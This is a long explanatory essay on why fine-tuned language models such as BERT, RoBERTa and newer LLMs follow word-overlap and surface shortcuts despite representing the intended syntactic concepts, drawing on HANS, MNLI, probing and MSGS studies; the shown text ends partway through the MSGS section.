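# Why fine-tuned language models adopt shortcuts when they already have the intended concept

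## What it means for a model to have a concept and not use it

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to decide by a property that happens to fit its training data instead of the one its trainers intended. A standard example comes from tests of whether one sentence entails another. "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer saw the doctor", since the lawyer may have been looking the other way. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge entailment and then tested it on pairs of this kind. BERT labelled them all as entailment, so its accuracy was 0 percent, compared with about 84 percent on the ordinary test for the same task.

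The error is odd because BERT already distinguished subjects from objects fairly well before fine-tuning on entailment. The model seems to have had the information it needed to answer correctly, but its answers did not depend on that information.

BERT learned English in pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from unlabelled text. The text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, roughly three billion words in total, and BERT was trained mainly to fill in hidden words. Fine-tuning is the much shorter second stage, which adapts the network to one task. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a collection of some 393,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers were given one sentence, the premise, and wrote another, the hypothesis. Each pair is labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". A small classifier on top of BERT outputs one of these labels, and fine-tuning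 adjusts the weights of both the classifier and BERT until the outputs match the labels as well as possible.

The training signal is all the information about the task that a model receives during fine-tuning. Here it consists of sentence pairs and labels, with no definition of entailment; in other cases it includes human preferences between answers, numerical rewards or a written instruction. The intended concept is the property the trainers want the model to base its decisions on. In this case, that property is whether the truth of the premise guarantees the truth of the hypothesis, and judging it requires at least keeping track of who did what to whom. A shortcut is another property that fits the training labels but not the task in general. In the example of the doctor and the lawyer, the likely shortcut is word overlap, where the model answers "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis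 also occurs in the premise. Researchers often call the intended concept the "target feature", and they call the shortcut a "spurious feature", "heuristic" or "bias". *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes models that use dataset bias and artifacts as shortcuts.

### Two rules that fit the same data

An example can have the intended concept, the shortcut, both or neither. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) divide their data into these four groups in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built sentences for all four groups in *Learning Which Features Matter*. In one of their tasks, the intended concept is that the main verb has the "-ing" form, and the shortcut is that the sentence contains the word "the". The sentences are strange because they come from templates.

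| Cell | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Neither | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Only the shortcut | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |
| Only the intended concept | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |

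All four sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so a model has to find the main verb to solve the task and cannot just look for the ending.

Suppose the training data come only from the "both" and "neither" cells. Let *t*(*x*) be 1 if sentence *x* has the intended property and 0 if it does not, and define *s*(*x*) the same way for the shortcut. The label is *t*(*x*). Because *t* and *s* are both 1 in the "both" cell and both 0 in the "neither" cell, the rules "answer *t*" and "answer *s*" give the correct output on every training sentence. Training error depends only on a rule's outputs on the training examples, so both rules have zero error, however many more sentences are added from these two cells. The rules "answer yes if both properties hold" and "answer yes if at least one holds" also have zero error.

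Training data of this sort are called ambiguous. A conflict example distinguishes the rules because the intended concept and the shortcut give different answers on it. The doctor and lawyer pair is a conflict example, since all the words match but there is no entailment. A conflict example in the training data, labelled as the intended concept requires, is a counterexample to the shortcut. Sentences with only the shortcut, labelled "no", rule out "answer *s*" and "answer yes if at least one holds", but a model could still learn to answer yes only when both properties hold. Only sentences that have the intended property without the shortcut, labelled "yes", can rule that out.

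When several rules fit the data equally well, which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference among those rules. Some such preference is unavoidable because, as Warstadt and colleagues point out, any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules (the basis of Nelson Goodman's well-known riddle about induction). Pretraining can instil this preference even if the network's design does not, and their experiments measure whether the preference it instils is helpful.

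Real training sets are rarely as clean as the two-cell case. According to Lovering and colleagues, 90 percent of the MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap have the label "entailment", so BERT saw some counterexamples to the shortcut. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary MNLI examples. On pairs like the doctor and the lawyer, their scores ranged from 0 percent, the result in the original experiment, to 66 percent, only modestly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The training data therefore did little to determine how a model would handle those pairs.

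### When a concept counts as available

An available concept is one that the model represents before fine-tuning. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it when a probe can read the concept from the model's activations, when the concept governs the model's behavior before fine-tuning, or when a little more training after fine-tuning brings it back.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal activations. In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues probed BERT for semantic roles, such as who pushes and who gets pushed in "Mary pushed John". They ran a sentence through BERT with its weights frozen, took the vectors that BERT had computed for the verb and one of the noun phrases, and trained a two-layer classifier to name the role from those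 vectors alone. Any information the probe had about the rest of the sentence therefore had to come through BERT. For the core roles, such as agent and patient, the probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 93.6 out of 100. A probe on BERT's context-free word vectors scored 74.9, so much of this can be guessed from the words themselves, and only the difference of almost 19 points is evidence that BERT's vectors encode information from the rest of the sentence. Even that evidence is limited, because a probe learns from its own labelled examples and, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes, may find information that the model doesn't use.

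Testing a model's behaviour before fine-tuning avoids that difficulty, because it requires no second classifier. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, took sentences from Wikipedia, hid the verb and compared the scores that BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. One sentence contains "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway, have", where a model that relied on the nearest noun would prefer "has". BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, chose the right form 96 to 97 percent of the time, with anywhere from one to four nouns of the wrong number between subject and verb. BERT learned to fill in hidden words during pretraining, so the test shows it using its knowledge of subjects in the task it was trained to do.

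It is unclear how abstract that knowledge is. Goldberg's figure for BERT-base fell to 83 percent when the sentences were made nonsensical by replacing content words with random words of the same grammatical type, and only 72 of the 383 nonsense pairs had any distracting noun. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) examined nonsense sentences more closely in *Does BERT really agree?* and found that BERT handles simple patterns but fails once a single distracting noun intervenes. Its skill with agreement must therefore depend partly on familiar combinations of words. This is a reason to treat availability as a matter of degree, and to check each time whether the concept is available for the kind of sentence the fine-tuned model got wrong.

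A model's recovery from a shortcut can also be evidence that it has the intended concept. If it adopts the concept after far fewer counterexamples than it would need to learn it from nothing, it presumably had the concept already. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They added about 400 pairs with subject and object exchanged to MNLI, about a tenth of a percent of the training set, and fine-tuned BERT on it. Accuracy rose even on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, going from 33 to 83 percent on misleading pairs with relative clauses. Four hundred examples of one construction could hardly have taught BERT English syntax in general. However, Min and colleagues started each time from the pretrained model, not from one that had already learned the shortcut. Their result therefore concerns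 what pretraining had made available and does not show how much of that survives ordinary fine-tuning.

### Three failures that look alike

We can't tell from a wrong answer about the doctor and the lawyer why the model got it wrong. The model may lack the concept, or it may have the concept and not apply it to the task. The labels may also reward something else, in which case the model learned what its trainers taught it, which was not what they meant to teach.

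One can test whether a model has a concept by fine-tuning it on a task where the labels follow the concept and no shortcut is available. Warstadt and colleagues ran such controls before they tested any preferences, because a preference between two properties means little in a model that represents only one of them. They tried and dropped a task of identifying sentences that contain antonyms, such as "the little girl likes the big dog". Only RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with far more pretraining than the other models they compared, could learn it. If one of the other models had ignored antonyms in a larger task, it would have done so because it lacked the concept.

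Min and colleagues named the two explanations that concern what the model knows or fails to apply. Under the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis", BERT's representations lack the syntactic information that entailment needs. Under the "Missed Connection Hypothesis", BERT extracts the information, but too few MNLI examples show that it bears on entailment. Missing knowledge has to be taught with many examples of each construction and helps little with others, whereas a missed connection should need only a few examples to fix, and the improvement should spread to constructions absent from the new data. The jump on relative clauses favours a missed connection. But accuracy on misleading passives was only 13 percent even with the largest set of exchanged pairs, over 1,200, and BERT may not represent passives well enough. One model can therefore have both problems on the same test, and an average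 score over all constructions hides this.

If the training labels reward something other than the intended concept, improving the model's knowledge won't fix the problem. One MNLI premise states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and its hypothesis adds that a report said so. The premise mentions no report, yet the pair is labeled "entailment". McCoy, Min and Linzen, whose 100 models all disagreed with this label, suspect that it is wrong. A few such errors do little harm. But if the labels match the shortcut more often than the intended concept on examples where the two give different answers, a model that understands the task perfectly will score worse in training than one that follows the shortcut. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the shortcut.

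McCoy and colleagues argued in 2019 that BERT already had information about subjects and objects, but that MNLI did not make clear how this information applies to inference. They thought fine-tuning was unlikely to have substantially changed what BERT could represent, because MNLI is so much smaller than the pretraining corpus. They did not test this by probing the fine-tuned model.

### The conflict between probes and challenge sets

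By 2021, two lines of research seemed to contradict each other. Probing studies repeatedly found that pretrained models encode rich grammatical structure, while studies with challenge sets repeatedly found that fine-tuned versions of such models behaved as though that structure were not there. Challenge sets are test sets built around conflict examples, so a model that follows the shortcut must fail. Both groups of studies had worked on BERT, and probes could recover semantic roles from it with better than 90 percent accuracy. A model that represents the lawyer as the one who sees in one sentence and the one who is seen in the other has the information it needs to reject the entailment. Lovering and colleagues started from this apparent contradiction and asked why a model would prefer a weak feature to a stronger one if its representations contain both and its training data support both.

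A model can pass a probe for a concept and still fail a challenge set that requires it, because the probe tests whether the information is present and the challenge set tests whether the model's decisions depend on it. Warstadt and colleagues argue that learning to extract a feature is separate from learning to prefer it. This distinction doesn't explain why a fine-tuned model prefers the shortcut.

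Lovering and colleagues suspected that it was too coarse to ask only whether a concept is present in a model. Two properties may both be readable from a model's activations with high accuracy, while one takes much more data and effort to detect. For example, it is easier to detect whether the word "dog" occurs in a sentence than whether "dog" is the subject of "run". They call this ease of detection extractability, and they propose that a model has encoded a concept well enough only if the concept is as easy to extract as the surface features of the text. By that standard, a probe that reads semantic roles at 93.6 has not yet shown that BERT could resist the shortcut, because nobody had measured how much more easily word overlap could be extracted from the same model.

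## Shared words taken for entailment

The entailment task is called natural language inference, or NLI. The shortcut behind BERT's error on the doctor and the lawyer comes from how crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to fit each label. One worker made the entailed hypothesis "She turned to him" by deleting two words from "Finally she turned back to him". Another turned "You outwitted me" into the contradiction "You have never outwitted me", mostly by adding a negation. Min and colleagues suggest that workers reused the premise's words to save effort. As a result, a model can partly predict a pair's label from how the worker wrote the hypothesis.

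Some of these habits are visible in the hypothesis alone. McCoy and colleagues cite two 2018 studies, by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues, in which classifiers that saw only the hypotheses predicted the labels far better than chance. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier without the premise can't have judged it. Some labels can be predicted from single words. "Not" often appears in contradictions, for example, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds the word. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this because the same workers wrote it, following the same instructions.

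### Three heuristics and the data behind them

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen proposed three shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, and counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one.

| Heuristic | What the model assumes a premise entails | A pair on which this fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
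| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The heuristics are nested because a clause is an unbroken run of words, and every such run is a selection of words. The counts for lexical overlap therefore include the cases counted in the other two rows.

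All these counts are small compared with the whole training set, in which only about one example in 1,500 contradicts the overlap heuristic. About half of those examples, 133 of 261, are weak evidence against the heuristic because the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right and still keep the heuristic if it also learns to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis drops a negation. The other 128 include the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", where a model must either work out which thing is a subcategory of which or memorise the pair.

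McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the shortage of contradicting pairs in MNLI comes from the crowdsourcing method. MNLI already covers several genres, so they doubted that choosing different texts would have helped.

### What HANS measured

To test whether models had learned the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues needed many sentence pairs of a kind that crowdworkers rarely write, so they generated a dataset from templates, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Each heuristic has ten templates, five where it leads to the right answer and five where it leads to the wrong one. HANS contains 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 pairs in total. One template produces "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran".

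The vocabulary rules out some other ways of getting the answer. Nearly all the nouns can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something unlikely, such as a book reading a student. When an example depends on which constructions a verb allows, that verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each of those constructions. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

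A model that follows the heuristics answers "entailment" to all 30,000 pairs. It scores 100 percent on the valid half, 0 percent on the misleading half and 50 percent overall. Later papers often give only the overall score. A score of 52 percent can mean that the model gets almost every misleading pair wrong, even though it looks like guessing.

BERT came close to this pattern. On valid pairs it scored 95 percent for lexical overlap, 99 percent for subsequences and 98 percent for constituents. On misleading pairs it scored 16, 4 and 16 percent. Three older models trained only on MNLI did even worse on most of the misleading pairs, with no score above 11 percent. One of them ignores word order, so no training could have taught it to distinguish the doctor's role from the lawyer's. That limitation doesn't explain BERT's low scores, because BERT takes word order into account.

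BERT's accuracy varied widely between constructions, which the averages don't show. It never rejected a pair with subject and object swapped, but it rejected 39 percent of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It also recognised about half the time that a clause under "if" or a similar word need not be true. A model that relied only on shared words would have failed on all of these, so BERT evidently used some information about structure, though too little to overcome the heuristic in most cases.

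HANS sentences are odd, and some would mislead a human reader, so McCoy and colleagues tested samples on 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76 percent accuracy, and three linguists, who averaged 97 percent. The crowdworkers' average excludes 105 participants who failed simple control questions. Crowdworkers from the same population score 92 percent on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on valid pairs (75 percent) and misleading ones (77 percent). If they had been relying on shared words, they would have made most of their errors on the misleading pairs, as the models did.

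### Repairing the training data

McCoy and colleagues tried to fix this by adding counterexamples to the training data. They generated another 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates, equal to about 8 percent of MNLI, and retrained the models on both sets together. BERT then scored 100 percent on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on the MNLI test set rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. The model that ignores word order still got only 26 percent of the misleading overlap pairs right.

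BERT might have scored perfectly on templates it had seen in training just because it had memorised them. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing on those six. Some of the improvement carried over to the templates left out. BERT's score on pairs of the doctor-and-lawyer type rose from 0 to 100 percent even when the added data contained none of them. Its score on sentences that begin with an adverb, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that they did, rose from 8 to 84 percent.

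After the repair, BERT mislabelled the kinds of passive that the added data left out. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails that the tourists supported the authors, and BERT had always labelled such pairs correctly before the repair. When McCoy and colleagues withheld this template from the added data but kept the misleading passives, BERT's score on the valid ones fell from 100 percent to 0. When they instead withheld the misleading passives and kept the valid ones, BERT got every misleading one wrong. In both experiments, BERT gave the withheld passives the same label as the passives in the added data. The first experiment's added data had no conflict examples for the rule "a passive premise means non-entailment", and the second's had none for the opposite rule, so adding counterexamples to one shortcut made another available.

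The benefit outside HANS was also uneven. On a separate set of sentences with comparatives, which HANS does not contain, the retrained BERT improved from 28 to 73 percent on short misleading pairs but only from 26 to 33 percent on long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

Min and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of learning by making their counterexamples from MNLI's own sentences, which vary much more than templates do. They took a hypothesis such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped its subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair "neutral". They generated the pairs automatically, without checking them, so some sentences were nonsense and some labels were wrong. For example, "neutral" is the wrong label when the buyer met the seller, because the seller probably also met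 the buyer. Adding these pairs to the training data did not reduce accuracy on MNLI.

With 101 such pairs, BERT got 53 percent of the subject-object exchanges in HANS right, and with 405 it got all of them right. The largest set, of 1,215 pairs, raised accuracy across all misleading overlap pairs from 28 to 73 percent. Some of that gain could have come from a new tendency to answer "non-entailment" whenever the words match, since accuracy on the valid overlap pairs fell. But that tendency alone would have lowered accuracy on valid pairs as much as it raised accuracy on misleading ones, and the best model did about equally well on both.

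Min and colleagues also added pairs with the words of both sentences shuffled and the label assigned at random. These might have helped if BERT merely needed to learn that shared words are unreliable evidence, but they brought no improvement. Examples showing that the roles of subject and object change the answer did help, and the effect extended to other constructions, including prepositional phrases, where accuracy rose from 41 to 89 percent. Like the gain on relative clauses, this result favours the missed-connection explanation.

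This explanation doesn't easily account for the results on passives. The exchanged pairs had helped little with them, and adding passive sentences instead helped even less, with BERT getting only 1 percent of the misleading passives right. BERT may represent passives poorly. Another possible reason is that Min and colleagues always put the passive sentence in the hypothesis, while in HANS it is the premise. BERT scored 100 percent on passives when McCoy and colleagues added both valid and misleading ones to its training, so it can learn the difference. But with about 1,000 examples of each, it could have learned the pattern from those examples alone, so the result doesn't show what it knew beforehand.

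Another way to test whether BERT lacks information is to supply it with each sentence. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) did this with Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs that show who does what to whom in a sentence. Averaged over ten runs, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI in the usual way scored 52 percent on HANS, and adding the graphs lowered this to 47 or 49 percent, depending on how they entered the model. With text and graphs together, BERT answered "non-entailment" far too often, even when the first sentence did entail the second. With the graphs alone, it answered "entailment" to 98 percent of HANS.

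So a model can learn a poor rule from MNLI even when its input states the roles explicitly, as one would expect if the training data rarely show that the roles matter. The evidence is modest because BERT was pretrained on ordinary text, which would have taught it little about this notation, and because the automatic parser that produced the graphs makes mistakes.

### One pretrained model, a hundred outcomes

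BERT's well-known score of 0 percent on subject-object exchanges came from one fine-tuning run. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for *BERTs of a feather*, the average on these pairs was 19 percent. The original run was therefore unlucky, though not unusually so given how widely the runs varied. BERT still falls far below chance on these pairs, but it does get some of them right.

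On ordinary MNLI examples, any two of the 100 models agreed on about 93 percent of the labels. Of the 9,815 examples in the development set, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. But their scores on the misleading lexical overlap pairs of HANS ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The scores were more uniformly low on the other two types of misleading pairs, with no model above 14 percent on subsequences or 24 percent on constituents. Chance therefore determined how far a model followed the broadest heuristic but rarely stopped it from following the narrower ones.

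These runs also strongly suggest that pretraining had given BERT some information it could use to tell valid overlap pairs from misleading ones. All 100 models scored at least 93 percent on the valid pairs, so a model that also rejects 55 percent of the misleading ones must be using some difference between the two groups, rather than rejecting more pairs overall. The other models could have learned to use that difference too, since all 100 started from the same pretrained weights. The difference need not be a full grasp of subject and object, because the valid and misleading pairs come from different templates and a model could respond to other features of the sentences.

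McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that many settings of the weights may give an almost equally low loss (error on the training data), so the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier can decide which one the model reaches. Later work gives this explanation some support. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that does relatively well on misleading overlap pairs and one that treats sentences almost as unordered collections of words. The groups lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them, so a model can't move gradually from the second group to the first without its training error rising on the way.

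McCoy and colleagues suggested making the outcome more reliable by building models with a stronger inductive bias towards syntax or by using training data that cover more constructions. With such data, a model that ignores syntax would no longer reach a low loss. They also concluded that a single run is weak evidence of how a kind of model generalises, even when every run gets the same score on the ordinary test.

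### Rare counterexamples and larger models

By 2020, larger pretrained models were doing better on HANS without any added data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned five models on MNLI, five times each, for up to 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four.

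| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Larger models and models pretrained on more text scored better on HANS. RoBERTa-large had the best overall score, 77, but if it still got nearly all the valid pairs right, it rejected only a little over half of the misleading ones.

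Even models with more pretraining rely on counterexamples in the fine-tuning data to use word order on HANS. Tu and colleagues removed such counterexamples from MNLI by deleting "neutral" and "contradiction" pairs, starting with those that had the most word overlap. As they removed more pairs, every model got worse on HANS. Once 6.4 percent of the training data was gone, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. RoBERTa-large withstood slightly more deletions than the others.

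Pretraining therefore seems to have reduced the number of counterexamples a model needs, but not to zero. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI with complete overlap and no entailment, while McCoy and colleagues counted 261. They must have counted differently, but on either figure these pairs make up less than 0.2 percent of the training set. RoBERTa still learned something about misleading overlap from so few pairs, in data where the shortcut usually works, which suggests that it already had much of the relevant syntax.

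Longer fine-tuning helped for the same reason. BERT-base reached its full accuracy on MNLI after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept climbing until about the tenth. Its training loss on non-entailed pairs with high overlap was still falling during that time and took more than 15 passes to come near zero. Developers commonly stop training when the ordinary test score levels off, which is before the model has finished learning from the counterexamples.

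The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the task. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to recognise paraphrases among questions from the website Quora, where pairs with the same words usually mean the same thing. The matching challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". Although the Quora data have 247 counterexamples, no pretrained model scored above 43 percent on PAWS. Even when trained directly on about 12,000 PAWS examples, the models had difficulty reaching 90 percent, whereas the same number of HANS examples quickly brought them to 100. PAWS sentences are more complex and about twice as long as those in HANS, which made the intended concept harder to learn. Results on HANS, with its short template sentences, probably overstate how easily a few counterexamples can correct a model.

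### Models of 2025 and 2026

*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers and reports that BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning still scores only 52 percent on HANS overall and about 10 percent on misleading overlap pairs. After finding candidate shortcuts, the method trains BERT so that it gains little from learning what those shortcuts already predict. This raised the score on misleading overlap pairs to an average of 54 percent over three runs, but with a standard deviation of 19 points. The variation between runs that McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 therefore still makes it hard to compare remedies.

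Much larger models show the same lopsided pattern after fine-tuning, though less severely. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models roughly seventy times the size of BERT-base, on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92 percent or more on ordinary MNLI examples and over 99 percent on the valid half of HANS. On the misleading half, Llama scored 39 percent and Qwen 45 percent, far better than BERT but still below chance. That small part of MNLI may contain very few counterexamples or none, so training on the full set could well give a better result.

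Gao and colleagues then tried to state the intended concept in words. They put a written principle for the task in front of every training example and tested the models without it. This changed little: Llama's score on misleading pairs rose by 3 points and Qwen's fell by 2. A second method worked somewhat better. It uses two written statements, one describing the right way to do the task and the other describing a tempting wrong way, and trains the model to minimise

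*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋).

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss on the examples, *L*₊ is the loss when the model is also given the right principle, and *L*₋ is the loss when it is given the wrong one. The weights λ and γ set how much the two statements count. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to do badly when it is told to use the shortcut, so training on an example that the shortcut could solve favors the shortcut less. Scores on misleading pairs rose to 48 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Qwen. The instruction helped, but far less than the 405 counterexamples had helped BERT on subject-object exchanges.

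Smaller models also rely more on word overlap when their training data favour it more. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on selections from MNLI. He varied the share of training pairs that fit the shortcut, meaning that pairs with above-median overlap were labelled entailment and other pairs were not. When 99 percent of training pairs fit the shortcut, Llama scored 96 percent on test pairs that also fit it and 81 percent on a test set where overlap and label were unrelated. Gemma scored 94 and 82 percent.

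If half of that second test set were conflict examples, Llama must have got about two thirds of them right, even though almost none of its training pairs had contradicted the shortcut. That is much better than BERT did on HANS, but Singh's conflict examples are easier. They are ordinary MNLI pairs with somewhat more or less word overlap than usual, and few of them require the model to distinguish sentences that use the same words in a different order.

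Results without fine-tuning are better but not perfect. Min, Yang and Wein asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, to judge the pairs without giving it any examples. It scored 91 percent on MNLI. On HANS it scored 82 percent, compared with 76 percent for the crowdworkers and 97 percent for the linguists. An earlier study by He and colleagues reported 75 percent for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores don't predict how they would do. HANS has been public since 2019, so its templates may be in recent models' pretraining data.

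A model can score higher on HANS without using syntax better. When Min, Yang and Wein added meaning graphs to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87 percent, but its score on MNLI fell to 75 percent. They attributed both changes to the graphs exaggerating small differences between similar sentences, which led GPT-4o to answer "non-entailment" more often. That answer is right for half of HANS but wrong for many ordinary pairs.

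Shared words still seem to matter to models of this generation in other material. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to be more accurate on inferences involving metaphors when the premise and hypothesis are worded more alike. This is only a correlation, and rewording a metaphor can also make the inference harder, so it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a failure on conflict examples would be.

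GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B do about equally well on MNLI, but they differ in size and in all of their earlier training, so fine-tuning may not explain why GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS and Llama 3.1 8B scored 70 percent overall. Measuring how much fine-tuning on MNLI adds to a model's reliance on shared words would require testing the same model on HANS before and after that fine-tuning.

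## Grammar against surface form: how much pretraining changes the preference

The entailment results suggest that more pretraining makes a model rely less on shared words, but they can't show how much of the effect comes from pretraining. The models Tu and colleagues compared also differ in design or training procedure, and judging entailment requires knowledge of word meanings and the world as well as grammar. For a cleaner test, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) pretrained a series of RoBERTa models on increasing amounts of text, then fine-tuned each one on artificial tasks where a rule about grammar and a rule about surface form both fit every training example.

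### Twenty ambiguous tasks

The tasks form the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which is built on nine yes-or-no properties of English sentences. Four are linguistic, and a model needs some knowledge of verb forms, parts of speech or sentence structure to detect them. The other five are surface properties, which depend only on the words "the" and "a", the number of words, or capital letters.

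| Property | Kind | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an irregular past-tense verb | linguistic | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Has an adjective | linguistic | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Is a control construction | linguistic | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Main verb ends in "-ing" | linguistic | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
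| Begins with "the" | surface | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Is longer than a set number of words | surface | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Contains "the" | surface | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Has "the" before "a" | surface | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Is in title case | surface | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

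In a control construction such as "Sue is eager to sleep", the subject belongs to both predicates, since Sue is eager and Sue would do the sleeping. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the whole event of Sue's sleeping.

Pairing each linguistic property with each surface property gives 20 tasks. One of them is the task described earlier, in which every training sentence has both an "-ing" main verb and the word "the", or neither. The fine-tuned model then has to label sentences such as these:

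- "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children." The main verb is "were impressing" and there is no "the", so the linguistic rule gives 1 and the surface rule gives 0.
- "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children." The main verb is "had impressed" and there is a "the", so the linguistic rule gives 0 and the surface rule gives 1.

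All the test sentences are conflict examples of this kind, and they come from different templates than the training sentences. In the training examples shown earlier, such as "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase", the main verb comes first. Here another verb comes before it, so a model that had only learned to check the first verb would get both sentences wrong. For properties that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the training and test sentences use different words.

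Warstadt and colleagues summarise a model's answers in a linguistic bias score. This is the Matthews correlation between the answers and the labels that the linguistic rule gives:

LBS = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of incorrect ones. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. If the two labels are equally common and the model answers a share *p* of each correctly, the formula reduces to 2*p* − 1. A score of −0.9 then means the model followed the linguistic rule on 5 percent of the test sentences.

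Scores near 0 are harder to interpret. A model that follows each rule half the time gets 0, and so does a model that guesses. A model that learned to answer "yes" only when both properties are present would answer "no" to every test sentence, which is also scored as 0 by convention.

A negative score shows a preference only if the model has passed a control task with no shortcut available, and MSGS includes such a task for each of the nine properties. Warstadt and colleagues left a model out of the summary results for a property if the model's correlation on that control task was below 0.7, or about 85 percent accuracy. The control tasks test the model on new templates, so it can't pass by memorising sentence patterns.

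### Represented early, preferred late

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve of the models themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth was the published RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on every task at three learning rates, for a total of 3,471 runs.

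Most models did almost perfectly on the control tasks. Even a million words of pretraining was generally enough for a model to learn from labelled examples to recognise an "-ing" main verb. But models with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on adjectives and control constructions.

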